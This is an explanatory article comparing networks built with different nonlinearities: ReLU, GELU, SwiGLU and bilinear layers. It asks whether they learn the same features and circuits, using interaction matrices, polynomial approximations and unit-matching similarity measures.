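# Do networks with different nonlinearities learn the same features and circuits?

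## What are these networks, and what would it mean for them to learn the same thing?

A neural network turns an input into an output by multiplying it by matrices of numbers, called weights, and applying a nonlinear function between multiplications. Engineers choose this function, called the nonlinearity or activation function, before training. Training then sets the weights, usually by gradient descent, which changes them in many small steps to reduce the error on example data. Several nonlinearities produce networks that perform about equally well, but the networks could still differ internally. Two networks that differ only in their nonlinearity might represent the same things and compute with them in the same way, or they might compute similar answers in different ways.

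Which of these is true matters especially for networks built from bilinear layers (defined below). These networks are polynomials in their input, and researchers can work out much of what they compute from the weights alone, but almost no deployed language model is built this way.

### The feedforward layer and its variants

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through alternating attention and feedforward layers. Attention layers move information between positions in the text. Feedforward layers, also called multilayer perceptrons or MLPs, process each position separately. They contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights, according to *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023). The designer chooses which nonlinearity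 these layers use.

The older kind of feedforward layer computes

FFN(x) = P σ(Wx)

Here x is the vector that enters the layer, with d entries. The matrix W has h rows and d columns, so Wx has h entries, one for each hidden unit, or neuron. The activation function σ is elementwise, meaning it acts on each of those entries separately. The matrix P, with d rows and h columns, brings the result back to d entries. Many layers also add constants called biases, which the formulas here leave out. Without σ the layer would compute PWx, and since PW is itself a matrix, any stack of such layers would be equivalent to a single linear map.

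The simplest common choice for σ is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. GELU is a smoothed version of ReLU, defined as GELU(z) = zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The original transformer used ReLU, while BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 used GELU (*Ghost in the Kernel*, 2026).

A gated linear unit (GLU) has a second input matrix V, of the same shape as W, and multiplies two projections of the input:

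GLU(x) = P((Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx))

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Each variant is named after its σ. SwiGLU uses Swish(z) = z·sigmoid(βz), GEGLU uses GELU, and ReGLU uses ReLU. The sigmoid in Swish is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. Gated layers have largely replaced the older kind. *Prox* (2026), a paper on sparser feedforward layers, calls SwiGLU the most widely adopted variant in modern language models and gives the open-weight families Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral as examples. Google's Gemma models use GEGLU, according to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025).

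Taking σ out of the gated layer leaves the bilinear layer:

Bilinear(x) = P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx))

A bilinear layer is still nonlinear, because each hidden unit multiplies one weighted sum of the inputs by another. If w and v are the unit's rows of W and V, the unit computes (w·x)(v·x), which expands to a sum of terms wᵢvⱼxᵢxⱼ. Each term is a fixed coefficient times a product of two inputs, so for any output direction we can collect the coefficients into one table, the interaction matrix, which completely describes the layer's effect in that direction. Feeding one bilinear layer into another gives a polynomial of degree four, and adding more layers raises the degree, but the result is still a polynomial. A whole transformer becomes a polynomial only if its attention changes too. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) do this in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* by replacing the usual softmax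 attention pattern with the product of two linear ones.

### Why researchers study bilinear layers

Sharkey's argument for bilinear layers starts by rewriting an ordinary layer, σ(Wx), as m(x) ⊙ (Wx), where m(x) is a vector of multipliers. With ReLU, the multiplier is 1 for a unit that fires and 0 for a unit that does not. Explaining the layer's output requires explaining m(x), but the only general way to find m(x) is to run the layer and divide the output of σ by its input, which makes the explanation circular. In a bilinear layer, the multiplier is Vx, a linear function of the input, so each output can be traced back to a sum of interactions between pairs of inputs. A SwiGLU layer falls between the two because its multiplier, σ(Vx), is linear up to the last step.

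Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned the idea into a working method that breaks interaction matrices into their eigenvectors. In a six-layer language model they had trained on simple stories, they traced how one layer handles phrases such as "not bad". An output that promotes words like "good" and "safe" switches on when signals for negation and for negative words occur together. Neither signal does much by itself, so the weights between them look like an AND gate. Pearce and colleagues say they picked this example by hand. The field is also small, and the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) counts only three substantive works on interpretability.

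Findings like this would apply directly to the models people use if developers switched to bilinear layers, but so far they have not. Bilinear layers come close to SwiGLU in quality, though *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) reports that they lag behind in some settings, and developers want something in return for even a small loss in performance. For now, a bilinear network is useful mostly as a stand-in for a standard one, and how useful it is depends on how closely the two resemble each other.

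Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues write that polynomial networks "train and function equivalently to ordinary deep networks". This is roughly what the literature reports about performance, but equal performance does not show that the networks use the same mechanisms. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that two models with identical input–output behaviour may carry out radically different computations, one relying on robust features of the data and the other on brittle shortcuts.

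### Features, circuits and universality

Most of the vocabulary for comparing the insides of networks comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on the image classifier InceptionV1. *Zoom In* defines a feature as a direction in a layer's activations, which can be a single neuron or a weighted combination of neurons that responds to some property of the input. Its best-studied example is the curve detector, a neuron that responds to curved edges at one particular orientation. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. For instance, InceptionV1's curve detectors get strong positive weights from simpler curve detectors that lie along the same arc, and negative weights from those with the opposite orientation. Later authors have used "feature" more loosely. Here it means a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a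 direction in its activations.

Olah and colleagues made three claims that they labelled speculative. The third, universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. Earlier research on this idea, under the name "convergent learning", showed that separately trained networks can develop highly correlated neurons. Olah and colleagues thought correlation was too weak a test, because a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies would fire on many of the same photographs and still be different features. They wanted someone to characterise several features carefully, show that the same features recur in other models, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them. Their own evidence fell short of this, and they called it anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors, and detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, in AlexNet, InceptionV1,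 VGG19 and a residual network.

These networks differ in depth and wiring, but all of them use ReLU, so the original evidence for universality did not show whether it holds across different nonlinearities.

Olah and colleagues also explained why universality matters. If it holds in a strong form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and consult it for each new model. If it mostly fails, they would have to study a few important models one at a time "and hope they stop changing every year". It could also hold in part, so that only some lessons transfer, and researchers would then need to know which ones apply to bilinear networks.

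### Four senses of "the same"

Two networks can agree in one respect and differ in another, yet research on universality mostly treats it as a single yes-or-no question, according to *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models of computer code. At least four kinds of similarity matter here. The networks may give the same outputs. Their activations may carry the same information, so that anything that can be read off one network's hidden layer can also be read off the other's. They may have the same individual features, matched one to one. Or they may have the same circuit, with matched features that connect to one another and to the output in the same way.

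These kinds of agreement are listed roughly from weak to strong. The order is only rough because two hidden layers can hold identical information while the final weights use it differently. In practice, people compare networks that already solve the same task about equally well, so each further kind of agreement is an extra requirement.

The function XOR (exclusive or) is small enough to show the gaps. It takes two inputs a and b, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Here are four ways to build it by hand, with the values of the hidden units for each input (a, b):

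| Network | Hidden units | (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, by difference | ReLU(a−b), ReLU(b−a) | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | sum of the units |
| ReLU, by counting | ReLU(a+b), ReLU(a+b−1) | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 1 | first unit minus twice the second |
| Bilinear, one unit | (a−b)(a−b) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | the unit itself |
| Bilinear, two units | a(a−b), b(b−a) | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | sum of the units |

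All four networks give the right answer on every input, but their hidden layers don't all carry the same information. The difference network's hidden layer distinguishes (0,1) from (1,0) but not (0,0) from (1,1), and the counting network's does the reverse. Both use ReLU, so this kind of mismatch can arise without a difference in nonlinearity. The two bilinear networks compute the same function for all numbers a and b, not just 0 and 1, because a(a−b) + b(b−a) = (a−b)². Even so, only the larger one's hidden layer records which input was on.

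Two networks can also have the same information but different features. Suppose a third bilinear network has hidden units (a−b)(a−b) and (b−a)(b+a). On the four inputs, its first unit computes XOR and its second shows which input was on, as +1 or −1. Adding and subtracting can convert these values into those of the two-unit network in the table and back again, so the two networks have the same information, but their individual units compute different features. Whether this counts as a real difference depends on whether a feature must be a single neuron or can be any direction, since a 45-degree rotation and a change of scale turn one hidden layer into the other. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that two training runs learn the same features if some rotation lines them up.

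Two networks can have the same features but different circuits. For example, both could have a bilinear layer with three hidden units that compute a(a−b), b(b−a) and (a−b)(a−b). One network could add the first two units and ignore the third, while the other could read only the third. Their outputs would be identical, because the first two units sum to the third. But deleting the third unit would leave the first network's output unchanged and make the second's 0 for every input.

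In the table, the ReLU network by difference and the two-unit bilinear network agree in every column. In both, one unit represents "a without b", the other represents "b without a", and the output adds them. So a change of nonlinearity does not by itself rule out shared features, or even a shared circuit, if we compare the roles of the weights rather than their values (the bilinear layer has two input matrices where the ReLU layer has one). But the match holds only on the inputs in the table. At a = 2 and b = 1, the first unit gives 1 in the ReLU network and 2 in the bilinear one. At a = 1 and b = 2, it gives 0 and −1. A mechanism that looks shared on the training data may therefore differ on other inputs.

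Trained networks can be as ambiguous as hand-built ones. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then searched all of its subnetworks. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly when run alone, and each had, on average, more than 500 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. They also tested two different algorithms for XOR by intervening on the network's intermediate activations, and the output always changed as each algorithm predicted.

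This concerns multiple explanations of one network rather than different mechanisms in two networks, but it complicates any comparison. If a single network supports several incompatible circuit descriptions, two researchers could extract different circuits from identical networks. A mismatch between the circuits reported for a bilinear model and a SwiGLU model is therefore weak evidence that their mechanisms differ, unless the same procedure produced both circuits. The problem eased somewhat when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, up to about four. But they found no sign that it disappears in larger networks. A bigger classifier of handwritten 0s and 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

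### Two expectations

One reasonable view is that the nonlinearity matters little, because the data and the task determine what is worth representing and the nonlinearity only affects how a network encodes it. For example, a network that has to classify photographs will do better if it detects edges and curves, whatever its activation function. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024) is a broad version of this view. It holds that as models grow, they converge on a shared representation of reality. Some apparent counterexamples may also be misleading. Small networks that Zhong and colleagues trained in 2023 on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) seemed to have learned unrelated circuits. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) reanalyses them and argues that their activations all trace out the same class of geometric shapes.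 If that is correct, the circuits are versions of the same solution.

The opposite expectation begins with training. A task usually has many solutions, as XOR does, and gradient descent settles on one of them by a path that depends on the nonlinearity. Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, write the change in a hidden neuron's input weights w at each step as

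Δw = Σᵢ εᵢ f′(w·xᵢ) xᵢ

The sum runs over the training examples xᵢ, εᵢ is the error on example i times the neuron's output weight, and f′ is the slope of the activation function. For ReLU the slope is 1 where the neuron is active and 0 elsewhere, so the neuron learns only from examples that already activate it, and any selectivity it had at random initialisation tends to grow. With tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens out at both ends, the slope is small wherever the neuron already responds strongly in either direction, which works against such specialisation. In their experiments both kinds of network solved the task, but the tanh networks came to arrange their hidden layers by the labels, while the ReLU networks kept more of the structure of the inputs. When the task was pure XOR, however, the hidden layers came out much alike whatever the nonlinearity.

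In the same update for a bilinear unit (w·x)(v·x), v·x takes the place of the slope. Because v·x can be large and can be negative, an example can push w in opposite directions at different stages of training, which doesn't happen in a ReLU unit. This gives some reason to suspect that bilinear and standard networks could learn different solutions, apart from any difference in which solutions they can express.

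Other work suggests that the choice of nonlinearity also affects which overall function a network learns. Neural networks tend to favour simple functions over complicated ones that fit the data equally well, and *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that the strong form of this bias depends on ReLU. With other activations, the bias varies with the magnitude of their inputs. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), a search over activation functions found some that generalise better on tasks where the usual bias does harm. Networks that generalise differently produce different outputs on new data, so their circuits differ too.

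Two networks with the same nonlinearity differ somewhat if they start from different random weights, and this difference is a baseline for testing the two views. If the data and task determine what is learned, changing the nonlinearity should add little to the baseline, but if the nonlinearity also affects what is learned, changing it should add a consistent difference. Both views could be right in different senses of "the same", because networks could share information in their activations but have different circuits that use it. That kind of agreement would be almost no help to someone hoping to carry a circuit over from a bilinear model to a SwiGLU model.

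## How different are the functions that the layers compute?

A layer can only learn functions that it can express, so part of the answer comes from algebra alone. A gated layer such as SwiGLU can reproduce any bilinear layer exactly if it has twice as many hidden units, while a layer of ReLU units can only approximate one. In the other direction, a quadratic function describes many standard units well but fails on units that rarely fire.

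### The interaction matrix

Choose an output direction u of a bilinear layer without biases. In a language model, u might be the direction that makes the word "good" more likely. The layer's output in that direction is a weighted sum over its hidden units:

u·Bilinear(x) = Σₖ cₖ (wₖ·x)(vₖ·x)

The vectors wₖ and vₖ are the rows of W and V that belong to unit k, and cₖ is the strength with which that unit contributes to direction u (entry k of Pᵀu). Multiplying out the brackets gives the table of coefficients introduced earlier, a matrix with d rows and d columns:

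u·Bilinear(x) = xᵀQx, where Q = Σₖ cₖ wₖvₖᵀ

The entries Qᵢⱼ and Qⱼᵢ both multiply xᵢxⱼ, so only their sum affects the output. We can therefore replace each with their average without changing the function. The result, ½(Q + Qᵀ), is the interaction matrix. The part left out, ½(Q − Qᵀ), contributes zero on every input. From here on, Q means the symmetric version.

A symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which it simply multiplies a vector by a number, the eigenvalue. If e₁, e₂ and so on are the eigenvectors, scaled to length 1, and λ₁, λ₂ and so on are their eigenvalues, then

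u·Bilinear(x) = Σᵢ λᵢ(eᵢ·x)²

Each term measures how well the input matches one pattern, squares the result and multiplies it by a fixed weight, called an eigenvalue. The terms do not interact, so we can study them one at a time, and their sum is exactly the layer's output. In a classifier of handwritten digits with 512 eigenvalues per digit, Pearce and colleagues found that only a small fraction were non-negligible.

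For the single product x₁x₂, the interaction matrix has ½ in its two off-diagonal entries and 0 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are ½ and −½, with eigenvectors along (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the decomposition reads

x₁x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)²/4 − (x₁ − x₂)²/4

Mathematicians call this the polarization identity, and the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses it to build products out of squares. The negation circuit described earlier has nearly the same form. The interaction matrix for its "not good" output has two eigenvalues that stand out, 0.62 and −0.66. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, and their contributions cancel. When a negation feature is also present, the positive eigenvector dominates. An approximation that uses only these two eigenvectors has a correlation of 0.66 with the output feature's actual activation.

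The interaction matrix describes what a layer computes but doesn't determine which hidden units compute it. The one-unit and two-unit bilinear networks for XOR in the earlier table have the same matrix, with 1 on the diagonal and −1 off it. Many larger layers could probably also use different hidden units to compute the same thing. Stacking the interaction matrices for all outputs gives a three-dimensional array, or third-order tensor, which P, W and V express as a sum of h simple terms, one per hidden unit. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* gives Kruskal's condition, which guarantees that this sum is unique apart from reordering and rescaling. The condition requires h to be less than about 1.5d, but feedforward layers often have h = 4d. Because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, some wide layers may still have a unique sum.

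### Inputs of opposite sign

A bilinear layer without biases gives the same output for x and −x, because every term in the eigenvector formula is a square. If one direction in a model's activations represents positive sentiment and the opposite direction negative sentiment, the layer cannot respond to just one of them unless a second feature is present to multiply with, such as negation in the "not good" circuit. Pearce and colleagues compare this behaviour to XOR. An eigenvector of an image classifier responds strongly when the image matches either its positive or its negative regions, but only weakly when the image matches both. In a clothing classifier, the top eigenvectors use this property to detect edges.

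Biases remove the restriction. If a unit's two projections have biases b and c, it computes

(w·x + b)(v·x + c) = (w·x)(v·x) + (cw + bv)·x + bc

Pearce and colleagues call the three parts the interaction, linear and constant terms. With enough such units, a layer can express any quadratic function. They report that trained layers often did not use this extra freedom and learned purely quadratic patterns. They left biases out of most of their models because this did not harm performance. The exception was a network that classified images by whether they were similar enough to a target or to the target's negative. Biases helped it greatly because this task requires a threshold.

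A transformer also adds each layer's input to its output, so the sum can differ between x and −x even when a bilinear layer gives the same output for both.

### Standard activations are half linear

We can split any function into an odd part, which changes sign when its input does, and an even part, which does not. For three common activation functions, the odd part is exactly z/2:

ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2

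GELU(z) = z/2 + z(Φ(z) − ½)

Swish(z) = z/2 + (z/2)tanh(z/2)

ReLU, GELU and Swish (with β = 1) all have the same odd part, z/2, because each multiplies z by a gate between 0 and 1 whose values at z and −z add up to 1. The gate is a step for ReLU, Φ(z) for GELU and the sigmoid for Swish. The functions differ in their even parts, which near zero are about 0.40z² for GELU and 0.25z² for Swish. ReLU's even part is |z|/2, which has a corner at zero and does not become quadratic however small the input.

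So an ordinary feedforward layer without biases computes the linear map ½PWx plus an even function of x. If the layer computes an odd function, the even part must be zero, leaving only the linear map. *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) shows that the only odd functions a two-layer ReLU network without biases can express are linear. The argument here is a short derivation of that result, and it also covers GELU and Swish. The only odd function a bilinear layer without biases can express is zero.

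These limits may matter less in practice than they seem to. *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (2020) reports that although two-layer networks without biases cannot approximate every function, they classified standard image datasets about as well as networks with biases. Zhang and colleagues also note that deeper networks without biases are more expressive than two-layer ones.

For a SwiGLU unit, write a for the plain projection of the input and b for the one that passes through Swish. The unit computes

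a·Swish(b) = ab/2 + (ab/2)tanh(b/2) = ab/2 + ab²/4 − ab⁴/48 + …

So the gated unit is half of a bilinear unit plus a correction that starts with the cubic term ab²/4. The size of the correction relative to ab/2 is tanh(b/2), which is 10% at b = 0.2, 46% at b = 1 and 76% at b = 2. When b is well above zero, the gate is open and the unit computes approximately ab; when it is well below zero, the correction nearly cancels the bilinear part and the unit outputs almost nothing. A smaller β shrinks the correction, and at β = 0 the unit is exactly ab/2, so researchers can fine-tune a gated model into a bilinear one by gradually lowering β.

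A ReGLU unit computes ab/2 + a|b|/2, where b is the gate input. The second term is always as large in magnitude as the first, bilinear term, so a ReGLU layer doesn't become almost bilinear when its gate inputs are small, whereas a SwiGLU layer can.

### AND in three kinds of layer

The AND of two binary inputs, a and b, is a natural test case because circuits often need to respond to a combination of features. A bilinear layer computes it with one unit, whose output ab is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise.

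An elementwise layer can imitate the product using the polarization identity. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, prove that four hidden units are enough for any smooth nonlinear activation. With GELU, the sum is

GELU(a+b) + GELU(−a−b) − GELU(a−b) − GELU(b−a)

When two units have opposite inputs, the linear parts of their outputs cancel and the even parts double. For small inputs, the result is about 0.80(a+b)² − 0.80(a−b)², which equals 3.19ab. With ReLU in place of GELU, the same arrangement gives |a+b| − |a−b|. This equals 2·sign(ab)·min(|a|, |b|), where sign(ab) is +1 if a and b have the same sign and −1 if they have opposite signs.

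The table compares the results, calculated directly from the formulas. The GELU sum is divided by 3.19 and the ReLU sum by 2 to put them on the same scale as ab.

| a, b | Bilinear unit | Four GELU units | Four ReLU units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.0197 | 0.1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 1, 2 | 2 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 2, 2 | 4 | 1.25 | 2 |

At a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the GELU version is within 2% of the product. At a = 1 and b = 2, it gives just over a third of the correct value. For large inputs, GELU's even part approaches |z|/2, so the arrangement computes something close to a minimum instead of a product. Lin and colleagues correct this by scaling the inputs down and the output up. Dividing a and b by ten brings the error back under 2%, but the output weights must then be a hundred times larger. They point out that ordinary training cannot reach arbitrarily large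 weights.

All three versions compute AND up to a constant factor on inputs of 0 and 1, but, like the XOR networks, they differ on other inputs. If both inputs double, the product quadruples but the ReLU version's output only doubles. If one input is much larger than the other, the excess doesn't change the ReLU version's output.

If the inputs are always 0 or 1, a ReLU layer with a bias can compute AND with one unit instead of four, as ReLU(a+b−1), so the choice of nonlinearity doesn't change the number of units this task needs. The gap is larger for products of many real numbers. Lin and colleagues show that a single hidden layer needs at least 2ⁿ elementwise units to multiply n numbers, which is 256 for eight numbers. Three bilinear layers can multiply eight numbers with seven units, by multiplying them in pairs and then multiplying the results. Several elementwise layers can also multiply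 in pairs, with four units per product, so depth removes most of the gap.

### How much of a standard unit is quadratic?

A bilinear layer with biases can express any quadratic, so one way to measure how far it is from a standard layer is to find the best quadratic approximation to each standard unit. The result depends on the distribution of the unit's input z, and a convenient choice is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

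Under this distribution, we can write an activation function as a sum of Hermite polynomials: 1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on. These polynomials are uncorrelated with one another, so each accounts for a separate share of the function's variance, and the best quadratic approximation consists of the first three terms. For ReLU(z), the constant, linear and quadratic terms contribute 1/(2π), 1/4 and 1/(4π) to the average squared output, which is 1/2 in total. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) derives the same three numbers as the start of a series for how ReLU responds to noisy inputs. The constant doesn't count towards variance, so the quadratic captures

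(1/4 + 1/(4π)) / (1/2 − 1/(2π)) ≈ 0.967

or about 97% of the variance. Most of this comes from the linear term, which captures 73% by itself.

The result changes when the unit has a threshold t. Let φ be the height of the normal curve at t, and q the probability that z exceeds t. For ReLU(z − t), the linear term contributes q² to the variance and the quadratic term contributes φ²/2. The total variance is (1 + t²)q − tφ − (φ − tq)². The figures below are calculated from these formulas and are not published measurements.

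| Unit | How often it fires | Variance captured by a linear fit | Variance captured by a quadratic fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(z) | 50% | 73% | 97% |
| ReLU(z − 1) | 16% | 37% | 80% |
| ReLU(z − 2) | 2.3% | 9% | 35% |
| ReLU(z − 3) | 0.13% | 1% | 6% |

The output of a unit that fires rarely is flat almost everywhere and then rises sharply, and a parabola cannot match that shape. By the same calculation, though, a polynomial of degree four captures 88% of the variance of ReLU(z − 2), and two stacked bilinear layers can produce polynomials of that degree. So the main problem for a unit with this threshold is the low degree of a single bilinear layer.

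Smooth activations are easier to fit. A quadratic captures about 98% of the variance of GELU(z) and more than 99% of that of Swish(z). A SwiGLU unit is harder to fit with a quadratic, even though it is a bilinear unit plus a correction. If a and b are independent standard normal variables, the best quadratic captures only about 82% of the variance of a·Swish(b). The cubic term ab² accounts for nearly all of the rest, and a cubic captures over 99%, so a SwiGLU unit is close to a cubic polynomial at these input sizes.

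### Quadratic approximations of trained networks

*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) extends the calculation from single units to whole trained layers. The method uses the weights of a feedforward or gated layer to find the polynomial that approximates the layer with the smallest average squared error, still assuming, as a simplification, that the layer's input x is normally distributed, with a known mean and covariance.

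Fitting a linear approximation is ordinary regression, except that formulas replace the sampled data. The regression requires the covariance between each input xⱼ and each hidden unit's output σ(yᵢ), where yᵢ is the unit's weighted sum of inputs. By Stein's lemma, this equals the covariance of xⱼ and yᵢ times the average slope of σ at yᵢ. The average slope has an exact formula for ReLU and GELU. For a quadratic approximation, Belrose and Rigg treat every product xᵢxⱼ as an extra input to the regression. They prove that the resulting integrals over many variables reduce to integrals over one. The method also works when the inputs come from a mixture of normal distributions, such as one for each class of image.

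Belrose and Rigg tested the quadratic approximation on a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Even at the end of training, it explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. Early in training, a linear approximation was nearly as good, but between about 500 and 4,000 steps it became much worse while the quadratic one hardly changed.

They also checked whether the approximation picks out directions that the network uses. They removed the components of every image along the directions that mattered most to the linear approximation. Removing four of these reduced the ReLU network's accuracy to below 50%, and removing ten reduced it to close to chance, although a person could still read the digits. This is causal evidence, but it mostly concerns the linear part of the approximation.

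The 95% figure also comes from favourable conditions. MNIST is simple, and the test inputs were artificial images drawn from a mixture of normal distributions, which matches the method's main assumption. The quadratic fit was only partly in closed form. Images with 784 pixels have more than 300,000 pairs of pixels, and the exact solution for a mixture required too much computation. Belrose and Rigg therefore started from the formula for standard normal inputs and improved the coefficients by gradient descent. They consider degree two the highest that is practical for large layers. Morala and Ucar (2025), in *nn2poly*, instead obtain a polynomial by expanding each activation function as a Taylor series. A Taylor series is most accurate near one chosen point, whereas Belrose and Rigg minimise the average error over all inputs.

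High explained variance can also hide the failure on units that rarely activate. By the formulas above, ReLU(z − 2) has about one sixtieth of the variance of ReLU(z), so a fit could miss such a unit almost entirely and still explain most of the layer's variance. This would matter a great deal if the unit detected something important.

Small language models have given less encouraging results than MNIST. In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) fitted the best linear map to each of the 36 feedforward layers in GPT-2, Pythia-160m and llama-160m. These maps explained between 22% and 99.6% of the variance. Adding a bilinear term raised that by a median of less than one percentage point, and by 13 points at most.

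This is only weak evidence against the idea that standard layers are roughly quadratic, because the test was narrow. The added term had only 16 products, while the original layers have 3,072 hidden units. In the second layer of llama-160m, which uses SwiGLU, a linear map explained 40% of the variance and the bilinear term raised this to 47.5%. A small GELU network with more parameters reached only 48%. Since small replacements of both kinds did poorly, the problem is probably their size. The experiment does show that a few products cannot account for the nonlinear part of these layers.

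Whipp's results also suggest that the activation function does not determine how linear a layer is. GPT-2 and Pythia-160m have the same width, depth and activation function (GELU), but a linear map explained 95% of the variance in GPT-2's second layer and 45% in Pythia's. Because models with the same activation function can differ this much, it is risky to attribute any difference between two single models to their activation functions.

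Explained variance was a poor guide to importance in these models too. In the first layer of llama-160m, a linear map explained 96% of the variance, but replacing the layer with that map raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 76 points. Adding the bilinear term, which consists of a few products, reduced the increase to 43 points, even though it raised the explained variance by only 0.2 percentage points.

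Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, tried higher-degree polynomials on GPT-2 small. He removed the best linear fit from each layer and then fitted polynomials of degree two to seven to the remainder, using the tokens on which the layer was least linear. They explained at most 6% of the variance in layer 9 and 26% in layer 11. Balogh attributes the poor fit to some neurons acting as switches. One neuron in layer 11 fired on 0.4% of the tokens that the layer processed almost linearly and on 81% of the least linear ones.

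This fits the general idea that polynomials do badly on sharp, selective units, but the failure is more complete than the Hermite calculation predicts. The switch neuron fires on about 11% of all tokens, and a quadratic would capture around 70% of the variance of a ReLU unit that fires this often on normally distributed inputs. The method may explain part of the difference. Balogh compressed the inputs to 50 dimensions, and a polynomial of degree seven in 50 variables can have 264 million terms, far too many to fit reliably to 100,000 tokens. He attributes the decline at higher degrees in layer 9 to overfitting. Overfitting is a weaker explanation for the poor fit at degree two, which has only 1,326 terms. The switching pattern also did not clearly reappear in the larger GPT-2 models, so it may be peculiar to a small network. Both Whipp's and Balogh's papers are single-author preprints on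 models that are tiny by current standards.

### What each layer can express cheaply

A polynomial approximation of a trained layer is one way to compare the two kinds of network. It is also possible to ask what each layer can compute exactly, and gated layers turn out to be much closer to bilinear ones by this standard. Since the odd part of Swish is z/2, subtracting Swish(−b) from Swish(b) leaves exactly b. Two SwiGLU units with opposite gate inputs therefore give

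a·Swish(b) − a·Swish(−b) = ab

for all values of a and b. A SwiGLU layer with 2h hidden units can reproduce any bilinear layer with h hidden units, with no error and no need for small inputs. The same holds for GEGLU and ReGLU.

An elementwise ReLU layer has no such construction. It computes a piecewise linear function, and *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) notes that such a function cannot equal a polynomial of degree two or more on any open region of inputs. A deep ReLU network can approximate one closely with a modest number of layers and units. According to *Optimal approximation of piecewise smooth functions using deep ReLU neural networks* (2017), multiplying two numbers with error at most ε takes about log₂(1/ε) layers and units, so halving the error adds only a fixed number. Conversely, no polynomial can equal ReLU on an interval that includes both negative and positive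 inputs, because a polynomial that is 0 on an interval is 0 everywhere.

The table gives the number of hidden units that one layer needs for some simple functions, if it may use biases.

| Function | Bilinear | ReLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A linear function, a | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A product, ab | 1 | approximate only | 2 |
| The absolute value of a | approximate only | 2 | approximate only |
| AND of two inputs that are 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

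A SwiGLU model can therefore implement any mechanism found in a bilinear model, using at most twice as many hidden units. This rules out one reason to doubt that such mechanisms carry over, namely that standard gated layers might be unable to implement them.

A trained SwiGLU model may not contain the same mechanism. Gradient descent would have to find pairs of units with opposite gates, or another arrangement with the same effect, and the algebra gives no reason to expect this rather than a solution that uses the gate as a switch. A SwiGLU layer can express both, and the gradients that determine which one it learns also depend on the nonlinearity. Only comparisons of trained networks can show which solutions they learn, and these comparisons require a way to measure whether two networks have learned the same thing.

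## How is similarity measured, and how much do two runs of one architecture agree?

Researchers measure the similarity of two networks in several ways, and the scores can differ sharply for the same pair because each measure counts some differences and ignores others. Some measures don't work when the nonlinearities differ. Every score needs a baseline from networks that differ only in their random starting point, or seed. A score of 0.6 between a ReLU network and a bilinear one means little until we know the score between two ReLU networks with different seeds.

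### Matching individual units

The most direct method pairs up hidden units. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, ran pairs of image classifiers on the same images, recorded the output of every unit, and computed the correlation between each unit in one network and each unit in the other. If aᵢ is the output of unit i in the first network and bⱼ the output of unit j in the second, the correlation is

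rᵢⱼ = E[(aᵢ − āᵢ)(bⱼ − b̄ⱼ)] / (sᵢtⱼ)

E is the average over inputs, āᵢ and b̄ⱼ are the units' mean outputs, and sᵢ and tⱼ are their standard deviations. We can then match each unit to the unit it correlates with most in the other network, even if several units share the same match. A stricter version uses the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation. If one network uses six units to represent faces and the other uses five, the stricter version matches one of the six to an almost unrelated unit.

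Both versions depend on which directions happen to line up with single units. Suppose the first network has two hidden units, x₁ and x₂, which are uncorrelated and have mean 0 and variance 1. The second network has the same two units rotated by 45 degrees:

y₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and y₂ = (x₂ − x₁)/√2

The two hidden layers contain the same information. But the correlation between x₁ and y₁ is 1/√2, or about 0.71, as is that between x₂ and y₂, and no other pairing has a higher correlation. Unit matching therefore gives a similarity of 0.71.

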